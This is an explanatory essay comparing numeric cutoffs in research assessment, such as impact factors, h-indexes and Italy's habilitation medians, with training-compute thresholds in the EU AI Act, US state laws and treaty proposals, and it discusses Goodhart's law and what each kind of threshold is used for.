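# Numeric thresholds in AI regulation: lessons from the reform of research metrics

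## Cutoffs in research assessment and in AI regulation

A threshold, or cutoff, is a fixed number on some measure, and crossing it changes how a person, journal, AI model or company is treated. Universities and governments have long used thresholds on publications and citations to help decide who becomes a professor and who receives a bonus. AI regulators began using thresholds in the 2020s, usually on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, set a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations.

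Research assessment has used numeric cutoffs for longer than AI regulation has, and since 2012 an organised reform movement has been asking universities and funders to stop basing career decisions on a few numbers. People who draft or judge AI thresholds can learn from that record, but the reformers were writing about scholars and journals, so parallels with AI models are nearly always inferences and can be wrong.

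Thresholds differ in how much they decide. Some fully determine the outcome, as when a university pays a bonus to any researcher who publishes in a journal that scores above a cutoff. A *trigger* only starts a legal duty or a closer look, and leaves the final decision open. A *pass mark* is a test score that a model must reach, or stay below, before a regulator or developer treats it as safe or exempt. Much of the disagreement over any particular number is about which of these purposes it should serve.

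### The measures

The *impact factor* is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in one year. Clarivate, a data company, publishes it annually. The latest edition covers 22,643 journals, according to the KTU Library notice *Clarivate Analytics Journal Metrics for 2025 and a Webinar* (2026). Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines the 2025 figure as the number of citations made during 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. A journal with 4,806 such citations and 1,015 articles and reviews has an impact factor of 4,806 / 1,015 = 4.7, and a small journal with 8 citations and 10 articles has one of 0.8.

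The impact factor counts citations to editorials and letters in its numerator but leaves those items out of its denominator, so a much-cited editorial can only raise the score. A few citations can also change a small journal's impact factor substantially. Since 2025, Clarivate has excluded citations to and from retracted papers. In its worked example, this rule removes two citations from a small journal, whose impact factor falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and four from a large journal, whose impact factor stays at 4.7.

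An average can also be far from every value it summarizes. If nine of a journal's ten papers get one citation each and the tenth gets 71, the average is 8.

The *h-index* scores individual researchers instead of journals. The physicist Jorge Hirsch introduced it in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. A researcher has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h. A researcher whose five papers have 25, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has h = 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations each, but fewer than five have at least five. A researcher whose five papers have 100, 90, 80, 4 and 3 citations also has h = 4, despite having 277 citations in total to the first researcher's 45. Hirsch considered this insensitivity to a few highly cited papers mostly an advantage, but admitted that it undervalues an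 author of a few seminal papers.

In the paper that introduced the h-index, Hirsch suggested, "with large error bars", that an h of about 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major American research university and about 18 for a full professorship. Administrators could copy these cutoffs more easily than Hirsch's warning that a single number gives only a rough approximation of a person, which he asked readers to remember in life-changing decisions such as tenure.

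*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. It is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second instead measures a chip's speed. If 10,000 chips each sustain 10^15 operations per second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eight times the European threshold. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. A model that answers 430 of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly scores 86%.

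### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each of these numbers is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. Citations stand in for quality, and training compute stands in for risk, because more compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more harm. *Guidance on the responsible use of quantitative indicators in research assessment* (2024), from DORA, one of the main reform organisations, prefers the word "indicator" to "metric" because "metric" suggests that somebody has measured quality directly. It notes that citations to papers within one journal typically range over two to three orders of magnitude, so the impact factor poorly predicts the citations of any single paper, let alone its merit.

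A loose proxy can still be useful as long as nobody has a reason to manipulate it. *Goodhart's law* describes what happens when someone does. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, quotes the sentence. Keith Hoskin reworded Goodhart's claim in the 1990s, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made his wording famous in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The popular form of the law therefore comes from arguments about universities, even if most people now meet it elsewhere.

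The slogan covers several mechanisms. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four of them, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists with short definitions:

- Regressional: the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so whoever selects hard on the proxy also selects for the gap between them. The example in *Embedded Agency* is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
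- Extremal: the relationship holds over the ordinary range and changes at the extremes.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but pushing up the proxy does nothing for the goal. Good papers attract citations; arranging for more citations does not improve the paper.
- Adversarial: people who know the proxy set out to game it.

*Gaming* means changing a measured number while leaving what it stands for unchanged or making it worse. Only the adversarial mechanism involves gaming, so a regulator who eliminated gaming would still face the other three mechanisms.

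The strength of Goodhart's law also varies. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed mathematically how the correlation between a goal and its measure changes as the measure is pushed higher. The result depends on the discrepancy between the two. If very large discrepancies are extremely rare, the top scorers on the measure still tend to be good. If the discrepancy has a long tail, so that extreme values occasionally turn up, the top scorers are increasingly those with extreme discrepancies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. According to the literature review in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the effect also depends on the thickness of the goal's own tail, and in some cases the law does not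 hold at all.

These results concern a measure that someone pushes as far as possible. With a threshold, a candidate far over the line does no better than one just over it, so effort should concentrate around the line. The two fields also differ in direction, because a researcher wants to be above a citation cutoff, whereas an AI developer usually has reason to stay below a compute cutoff that brings duties. Both points follow from the incentives and are not theorems from the Goodhart literature, but they affect how much of the evidence from research assessment applies to AI regulation.

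### The Italian habilitation

The best-documented experiment with cutoffs in academic careers is Italy's *Abilitazione Scientifica Nazionale* (here, the Italian habilitation), which ran from 2012 to 2026. Under a 2010 law, applicants for permanent posts as associate or full professor first had to qualify nationally for that rank and discipline. Universities still did their own hiring, so qualifying did not guarantee a job. Candidates who failed could not apply for qualification again for two years.

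Italy's older competitions for professorships had a reputation for unfair selection. *Assessing evaluation procedures for individual researchers* (Marzolla, 2016) explains that the ministry added bibliometric indicators partly to limit unfairness. Germany, France and Spain have comparable qualifications, but to Marzolla's knowledge, only Italy's relied explicitly on indicators of productivity and impact.

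*Quantitative Analysis of the Italian National Scientific Qualification* (Marzolla, 2015), an earlier paper by the same computer scientist, sets out the rules. In the sciences, engineering, medicine and psychology, where citation databases are fairly complete, the evaluation agency computed three indicators for each candidate: journal papers, citations and an h-index. In most of the humanities, law and social sciences, it counted books, articles and chapters, and papers in a list of "top" journals as three separate indicators.

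The agency adjusted all of these for career length, because counts grow with age. For papers, it multiplied the raw number by 10 and divided by the candidate's "scientific age", the years since their first publication, with a minimum of ten. Someone who first published in 1993 had a scientific age of 20 in 2012, so 40 papers became 20. Someone who first published in 2005 had a scientific age of eight, which was raised to the minimum of ten, so 18 papers stayed 18. Before computing the h-index, the agency multiplied each paper's citations by 4 and divided by the paper's age in years, counting the year of publication. Twenty citations to a 2005 paper and five to a 2011 paper both came out as ten.

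The threshold for each indicator was the median among serving professors of the rank and discipline in question. Candidates in citation-database fields had to score strictly above at least two of the three medians, and candidates in other fields strictly above at least one.

In an example from Marzolla, the medians in a discipline are (10, 13.2, 7) for papers, citations and h-index. A candidate with (11, 15, 6) exceeds the first two medians and can proceed. A candidate with (13, 12, 7) exceeds only the first, because 12 is below 13.2 and 7 only equals the median. That candidate cannot proceed, though an h-index of 8 would have been enough.

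Those who cleared the medians went on to a committee of five full professors, four from Italian universities and one from abroad, which read the application and decided. At first, clearing the medians was necessary but not sufficient. But the ministry's decree was ambiguous, because one clause required candidates to exceed the medians and another let committees depart from that requirement if they gave reasons. In January 2013, with the first round already under way, the ministry settled on the permissive reading, so a committee could qualify a candidate who fell short if it explained why. The result was a *threshold-plus-judgment regime*, in which a numeric threshold was used to sort the cases and people with stated criteria could confirm or overturn the outcome.

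The first round ran from November 2012 to August 2014. It drew 59,149 applications in 184 disciplines, about 320 per committee, and 25,342 of them (42.8%) succeeded. That rate excludes an unknown number of people who dropped out earlier because of the medians. The agency told candidates the medians and their own scores before the deadline, so those who fell short could withdraw. Marzolla noticed that the serial numbers on the application forms ran up to 94,765. The gap between that number and the final count includes both withdrawals and forms that people started but never submitted, in unknown proportions.

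The share of successful candidates ranged from 15.1% to 81.1% across disciplines. Marzolla attributes this to committees applying different criteria, not to some fields having very weak applicants. This is an inference from outcome statistics, not from observing the committees, but a spread that wide is hard to explain otherwise. So a common numerical rule did not produce a common standard once the committees had discretion.

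Elsewhere the cutoffs were often cruder. Hicks, Wouters and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2015 that several universities based promotion on threshold values of the h-index and on the number of articles in "high-impact" journals. Some universities in Scandinavia and China distributed research money or bonuses by formula, for example a payment for each article in a journal with an impact factor above 15. Chinese universities and hospitals also wrote minimum numbers of papers in indexed journals into their promotion rules. No committee judges the article when a cash bonus is awarded by formula, so an article in a journal with an impact factor of 14.9 misses the bonus whatever its content.

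### What the reformers asked for

The *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA), published in 2013, was the first of the three main reform documents. It came from a group of journal editors and publishers who met in San Francisco in December 2012, at the annual meeting of the American Society for Cell Biology. By DORA's own count, more than 25,000 people and organisations have since signed it.

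The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment is aimed narrowly at journal-based metrics such as the impact factor. Its general recommendation is that nobody should use them as a substitute measure of the quality of an individual article, to assess an individual scientist, or in decisions on hiring, promotion or funding. The declaration criticises the impact factor because citations within a journal are highly skewed, the figure depends heavily on the field, editors can manipulate it, and the underlying data were not open to the public. It also says that the impact factor began as a tool to help librarians choose which journals to buy. According to Clarivate, Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised it to select journals for a new citation index. Both accounts describe a tool for choosing journals, which universities later used to select researchers.

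DORA's other seventeen recommendations allow many uses of numbers. The declaration asks publishers to offer a range of article-level metrics, which researchers may cite as evidence of the impact of particular papers. It also asks publishers to rely much less on the impact factor in their advertising, ideally by dropping it or by showing it alongside several other journal measures. Institutions should be explicit about their criteria for hiring and promotion, and companies that supply metrics should open their data and methods and state what they count as manipulation.

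The declaration did not cover researchers' own h-indexes, and people kept asking about them. In its 2024 guidance, DORA's task force extended the approach to other indicators without banning any outright. An institution that uses the h-index should be able to explain what it reveals about an individual and how it allows for age, career breaks and discipline. The guidance is firmer on field-weighted citation impact, where a score of 2 means twice the citations expected for papers of the same field, type and year. It advises applying the score only to large sets of papers, typically thousands, and never to one person. The limit is based on how much data lies behind the score. The same reasoning applies fairly naturally to AI, since a compute figure summarises a whole training run and a benchmark score may rest on a few hundred questions.

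The *Leiden Manifesto*, published in 2015 by Hicks, Wouters and other specialists in measuring science, sets out ten principles for measuring research well. Numbers should support expert assessment and never replace it. Indicators should fit the mission of the group under review and protect research of local importance, which databases that mostly cover English-language journals tend to miss. Evaluators should keep their methods open and simple, let the people being evaluated check the data, and allow for differences between fields. They should judge individuals on a whole portfolio, avoid false precision, anticipate how indicators will affect behaviour, and revise the indicators regularly.

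Several of the Leiden Manifesto's principles bear directly on cutoffs. The manifesto objected that impact factors were given to three decimal places mainly to avoid ties, when the uncertainty of citation counts justified only one. Clarivate moved to one decimal in its 2024 release, and many more journals now tie. The manifesto also recommended that researchers be able to verify the data about themselves. The Italian agency never released the publication lists behind its medians, so nobody outside the agency, including the candidates it had excluded, could recompute the cutoffs. Marzolla listed this among the procedure's faults. The manifesto also gives the example of computer scientists whose h-index is around 10 in one database and 20 to 30 in another. A cutoff of 18 would pass or fail the same person depending on which database the office used.

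The Leiden Manifesto treats simplicity in an indicator as a virtue because it brings transparency, but warns that simplistic indicators distort what they record. Drafters of AI rules face the same trade-off, because a count of operations is easier to state and check than any richer measure of danger.

The third document, EUA's *Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment* (2022), is the most institutional. The European University Association (EUA) drafted it with the European Commission and Science Europe, an association of research organisations. More than 350 organisations from over 40 countries had expressed interest in the process, according to *The Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment is now final* (2022) by the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which signatories may join. The Commission signed the agreement that November and also endorsed DORA, according to Agence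 Europe's *European Commission joins two initiatives to promote qualitative reform of research assessment*.

Of the ten commitments signatories make, two matter most here. One is to base assessment primarily on qualitative judgement, with peer review at its centre. The other is to abandon "inappropriate uses" of metrics, in particular of the impact factor and the h-index. The EUA text lists three such uses: relying exclusively on counts of papers, patents, citations or grants to assess quality or impact; judging a piece of work by metrics of the venue, format or language in which it appeared; and relying on any other metric that does not properly capture quality.

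Whether a practice complies with the agreement depends largely on the word "exclusively". An appointments committee that reads a candidate's work and also looks at their citations is within the agreement. A rule that rejects everyone below a citation threshold before anybody has read their work seems to fall outside it, though the text has no clause on cutoffs. The rule of thumb in the agreement's toolbox is to use quantitative indicators for quantitative things such as publications, funding and students, and to be very cautious about using them for quality or excellence.

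The agreement is not legally binding. Signatories promised to share an action plan and how they had begun by the end of 2023 or within a year of signing. They also promised to complete at least one cycle of reviewing their criteria by the end of 2027 or within five years of signing. Progress reports are mostly self-assessments.

All three documents therefore let numbers inform decisions but leave the deciding to people. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), a British commentary from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), takes the same position and recommends treating metrics "as diagnostic tools, not final judgements". This is close to accepting thresholds that trigger a review and rejecting cutoffs that settle the matter alone. Applied to AI, it would mean that a compute figure could start an inquiry, but people who have examined the model would judge whether it is dangerous.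 None of the three documents concerns AI, and the approach does not transfer automatically. Examining a frontier model for dangerous abilities, unlike reading a candidate's five best papers, is an unfamiliar task that few people are competent to do.

Research assessment also provides an objection to replacing cutoffs with expert judgment, which is that experts can be biased. Italy introduced its medians because people did not trust professors to choose professors fairly. The EUA agreement calls peer review the most robust method known for assessing quality, but concedes that it is prone to biases like any other method. It responds with principles for good peer review and a commitment to find the money and staff that reform needs. Italian reformers might have preferred the answer from Hicks and Wouters, who argue that quantitative evidence can challenge peer reviewers' biases, so a committee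 should have to consider the numbers while remaining responsible for the decision.

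## What crossing an AI threshold sets off

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that base a developer's duties on the compute used to train its model. None of these laws bans a model for being too large. Some proposals for international treaties would, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Copying a number from one of these texts into another can therefore produce a very different rule.

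### The European Union

The AI Act puts duties on providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Providers have additional duties if the model carries *systemic risk*. The Act ties that risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

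Such abilities are hard to establish before anyone has tested the model, so the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total (European Commission, *Article 51*). A package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change this article (official text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

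A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, so a notice can be due long before the model exists. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the estimate. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The presumption holds unless the provider rebuts it, and the Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, which makes it subject to the same duties.

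The 2025 guidelines added two lower figures. The Act gives no number for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, so the Commission chose an "indicative criterion" of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, in a model that can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute. The Commission had first proposed a lower figure, but raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which universities and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

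A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion but is not general-purpose, because it can only transcribe speech. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold counts as general-purpose because it can do a wide range of things. Providers of general-purpose models must document them for authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk.

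The other figure applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. A modifier becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original carries systemic risk and the modifier cannot learn or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, that is a sixth of the threshold for a modifier who knows the figure. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold at present.

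According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The United States

According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in operation anywhere. As Ansari (2026) summarises it in *Beyond Training*, the order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it on taking office. California's legislature had meanwhile passed SB 1047, which also defined the most advanced models by compute, but the governor vetoed it.

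The next California bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a *frontier model* as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or other substantial retraining by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold.

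Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases such a model, giving the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

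Heavier duties apply to *large* frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which includes capability thresholds they choose themselves, and must give the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

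New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two numbers. The Morrison Foerster alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced the act's compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), allows 72 hours for reporting an incident. New York also comes closest to a prohibition. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs. A developer can meet both conditions whatever the model can do.

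Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. It has the same thresholds and adds annual audits by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer may pay its auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

### Treaty proposals

Treaty proposals differ much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI. Four of the eight name compute thresholds. The strictest, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would monitor training above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^24. It would also prohibit further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, and monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would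 prohibit training above 10^25 FLOP. The proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre would both require a licence above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit training above 10^27. Both would also cap computing speed, at 10^19 FLOP per second in Miotti's proposal and 10^20 in Aguirre's.

| Instrument | Threshold | What crossing it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; notification and systemic-risk duties | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
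| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus certain kinds of output | Indicates that the model is general-purpose; documentation, copyright and data-summary duties | Non-binding guidance, in use |
| EU guidelines, modified models | More than a third of the original model's compute | Modifier becomes a provider | Non-binding guidance, in use |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
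| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier tier above $500 million revenue | Model reports and incident reports; risk framework for the heavier tier | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement for the heavier tier | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement and annual audit for the heavier tier | Takes effect January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
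| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring, then prohibition | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibition | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP | Licence, then prohibition | Proposals |

The 10,000-chip training run in the earlier example came to 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, but California would require nothing of it. The developer would need a licence under the proposals from Aguirre and from Miotti's group, and the run would be illegal under the other two proposals.

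### Four jobs for a number

A drafter has to decide what a threshold will do before choosing the figure. It can exclude a case outright, trigger a closer look, create a presumption or feed into a score. Any threshold can lead to a wrong inclusion, where a harmless model falls on the regulated side, or a wrong exclusion, where a dangerous model does not. How serious each mistake is depends on what the threshold does.

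Excluding an AI model outright means banning it. If the threshold wrongly bans a model, the model's benefits are lost, and nobody discovers the mistake because the model is never built and tested. Minimum publication counts for promotion have the same defect, since the committee never reads the work of the people the rule turns away. Wrongly leaving a model out of the ban is also serious if the ban is the only safeguard, because a dangerous model just under the threshold then goes unchecked. Three of the four treaty proposals address this by adding a lower threshold for monitoring or licensing.

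When crossing a threshold only triggers a closer examination, wrongly including a harmless model does little damage and tends to be corrected, because the examination can show that the model is harmless. Wrongly excluding a dangerous model is more serious, because the examination that would have exposed the danger never takes place. This is a reason to set the threshold lower for an examination than for a ban. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute as a filter that leads to further scrutiny, because compute does not measure how harmful a model is. However, a very low threshold causes problems if few people are qualified to examine the models. Italian committees in the first habilitation round had about 320 applications each, and a regulator with a similar number of models would probably not look at any of them very closely.

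Suppose a regulator is considering whether to lower a threshold to cover one more group of models. Let p be the share of those models that would do serious harm, L the size of that harm, q the chance that covering a harmful model prevents it, and c the cost of covering each model. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if p × q × L is greater than c. Suppose L is $1 billion. If crossing the threshold triggers a report that costs $1 million and prevents the harm one time in ten, lowering it is worthwhile when more than 1% of the models are dangerous. If crossing it triggers a ban that always works but destroys $500 million of value per model, more than 50% of them have to be dangerous. The inputs are invented, but they show why a threshold that is sensible for a reporting duty may be indefensible for a ban.

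Under the European rule, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to be among the most advanced. The provider must produce the evidence that it is not, and must meet all the duties while the Commission considers the argument. That seems reasonable when a model is wrongly included, since the provider knows the model best and wants the error fixed. But companies have little reason to argue that their own small models are dangerous, so the power to designate models below the threshold is of little use unless the regulator looks for them itself.

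A number that feeds a score is one input among several. When the Commission judges a rebuttal, it considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, along with benchmark results and other evidence. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 therefore has a better chance of a successful rebuttal than one at 9 × 10^25. Ansari describes a proposal by Watson for a weighted framework that would combine compute with other sources of capability. Scoring lessens both kinds of mistake because no single figure decides the case, but someone has to choose the weights and defend them to a company that disagrees. If the regulator then sets a threshold for the total score, a small difference can again decide the outcome. The Italian requirement to beat two medians out of three was a simple score with a threshold of this kind.

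A threshold can have different effects above and below it. Under the three state laws, a model above 10^26 operations triggers duties, but these don't settle what happens to the model, while a model at 9 × 10^25 is exempt regardless of its capabilities. California encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models.

The revenue condition reduces the burden of wrong inclusions, since a small company that crosses the compute threshold has only the light duties. But it can also wrongly exclude companies. Gross revenue does not include money from investors, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers could train one of the largest models and never have to write a risk framework. When it passed SB 53, the California legislature accepted that smaller companies, and models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk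 in future, and that it might then have to legislate again.

### Rules and standards

The AI Act's "high-impact capabilities" and its 10^25 FLOP threshold illustrate the distinction lawyers draw between standards and rules, which the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow analysed in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, sets the content of the law before people act. A *standard*, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of that content for a court or official to settle afterwards. Rules are harder to write, because lawmakers must work out the answer in advance. Standards are harder to use, because people have to guess how an official will apply them and the official has to decide each case afresh. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be worth the extra effort of writing them when many similar cases arise, and that standards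 tend to be better when cases are rare and varied.

This argument helps to explain why cutoffs spread in universities. Italy's first round had 59,149 applications to judge. The argument also fits the Commission's choice of a number at the 10^23 level, where many companies, some of them small, have to work out whether the Act covers them. The Commission said it wanted a test that is simple to check because of the burden on those companies. For the largest models, Kaplow's reasoning points towards a standard, because far fewer developers train them, the models differ, and much may depend on each decision.

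The need for advance notice favors a count of operations over a standard based on what a model can do. Developers commit money and chips to a training run before they know the model's abilities, so while planning they can't easily tell whether an ability-based standard will apply. From January 2027, a California department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complex the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A count of operations does well on the first two criteria, but how well outsiders can verify it depends on what evidence they can see.

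Kaplow also pointed out that people often compare a simple rule with a complex standard and then blame the simple rule's bluntness on its being a rule. A rule can be as detailed as its drafter likes. Italy adjusted its indicators for age and set separate medians for each discipline and rank, and the European criterion for general-purpose models combines compute with the type of output. A drafter who finds a single number too crude could add conditions before leaving the decision to officials, though each condition makes the rule harder to follow.

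European and American laws combine the standard and the number differently. In the AI Act, the standard is the test, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP is provisional evidence that a model meets it. The Commission says the standard is not tied to a fixed level of ability, so it will rise as the most advanced models improve. In the American state laws, the number is part of the definition, so a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if its developer shows that it is mediocre.

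### Which side of the line people want to be on

Researchers who cheat to get above a cutoff would add papers or citations, while developers who cheat to stay below a compute trigger would leave operations out of the count. The omissions would probably be harder to detect, because extra citations appear in databases that other researchers can search, whereas the missing operations are in logs that the developer keeps. This contrast is an inference from incentives, but it suggests that regulators should not expect the checks that work on citation padding to work on compute.

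The incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on the consequences of crossing it. A company that expects a much better model from ten times the compute is unlikely to give that up to avoid publishing a release date and a list of languages. The incentive should be stronger for a developer that needs only slightly more compute than the threshold, and stronger still for one that releases open-source models in Europe, since going over 10^25 FLOP adds systemic-risk duties and ends its exemption from documentation requirements. Under a treaty that banned training above a certain figure, developers would probably train models just below it.

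Developers can have reason to want either high or low benchmark scores. If a high score on a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon brings restrictions, the developer benefits from a low score, but it wants a high score on a test of how reliably the model refuses such requests. A single benchmark can also create both incentives. A provider that tries to rebut the European presumption has to submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and weak results help its case, but its sales staff would like to show customers strong ones. The regulator can at least compare the submitted results with the advertised ones.

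## Choosing what to measure

Drafters have to choose a proxy before they can argue about the number. A good proxy tracks what matters, and people know its value early enough to act on it. Outsiders can check it, it is hard to manipulate, and a given value means the same thing across cases.

Most of these tests also come up in the debate over AI. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a measure by listing similar features. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, raises much the same questions about timing, ease of measurement and outside verification as SB 53's annual review. Citing earlier AI policy in New York, it warns that a law may achieve little if companies alone determine whether it covers them. Comparability matters most in research assessment, where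 committees often compare people of different ages and from different fields.

### A journal's average and a single paper

The impact factor is timely because it is available on the day a paper appears, while the paper's own citations take years to accumulate. Outsiders can also check it if they pay for the database. In *The Journal Impact Factor*, Larivière and Sugimoto (2018) used licensed data to recalculate the 2016 figure for the biology journal *Cell* and got 30.6, close to the official 30.4.

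A journal's impact factor is a poor guide to the quality of a single paper. Larivière and Sugimoto counted the citations to each paper in four biochemistry and molecular biology journals with impact factors from 5.5 to 30.4. In each journal, only 28% to 29% of papers had at least as many citations as the impact factor. The share was close to 30% in most other journals, and it reached 50% in only 141 journals, 1.3% of the total. So using a journal's impact factor to predict a paper's citations gives too high a number about 70% of the time.

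Two journals can also have the same average citation count even though their individual papers are cited very differently. In an example from *The skewness of computer science* (2009), one journal's papers have 1, 1, 1 and 97 citations and the other's have 25 each. Both average 25, but a random paper from the second journal has a 75% chance of having more citations than a random paper from the first.

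These figures show that the impact factor predicts a paper's citations poorly, but this matters only if citations are a good measure of the paper's value. *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles* (2017) describes two ways citations could become skewed. In the first, a journal's papers differ greatly in value and their citations reflect this, so the journal's average is a poor guide to the value of any one paper. In the second, the papers are similar in value and the skew comes from cumulative advantage, in which papers that already have citations attract more. The journal's average could then be a better guide to a paper's value than the paper's own citation count.

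Citation data alone can't settle which scenario is right, but one finding supports the second. Larivière and Gingras compared identical papers published in two journals and found that the copy in the journal with the higher impact factor received twice as many citations on average. Since the content was the same, citations partly reflect where a paper appeared. But this also means that a high impact factor attracts some of the citations that then seem to justify it. *Citation Statistics* (2009) probably gives the fairest verdict, calling the information that the impact factor gives about a single paper "surprisingly vague". An appointments committee can judge the paper by reading it, so it doesn't need the impact factor.

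Comparisons between fields are worse. Larivière and Sugimoto found an average impact factor of 1.0 for mathematics journals and 3.5 for biomedical research. A mathematics paper cites about 17 items in the database and a biomedical paper about 43, so mathematics papers have fewer citations to receive. Mathematicians also cite older work, much of it outside the two-year window. That window catches 16% of the citations a physics paper collects over 30 years but only 7% of a psychology paper's, even though psychology papers collect more in total.

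### Why h-indexes differ by field and never fall

The same citing habits should affect the h-index. In a field that mostly cites itself, the average paper receives about as many citations as it gives. Suppose a biomedical researcher has ten papers with 50, 40, 30, 20, 15, 12, 10, 8, 5 and 3 citations, for an h-index of 8. A mathematician of the same standing, in a field where citations are 38% as common, would have about 19, 15, 11, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, for an h-index of 5. This estimate is based on the length of reference lists, and the real gap between two fields may be larger or smaller.

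An h-index never falls, apart from corrections to the database, because papers stay published and citations accumulate. The h-index of a researcher who stopped working in 2005 can still rise in 2026. A cutoff on the h-index therefore can't separate active researchers from retired ones, and it favours long careers, which is why the Italian agency adjusted for age. The h-index is also fairly easy to raise. The researcher in the first example, with 25, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations, needs only three more to move from 4 to 5, one for the fourth paper and two for the fifth.

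### Agreement with peer review

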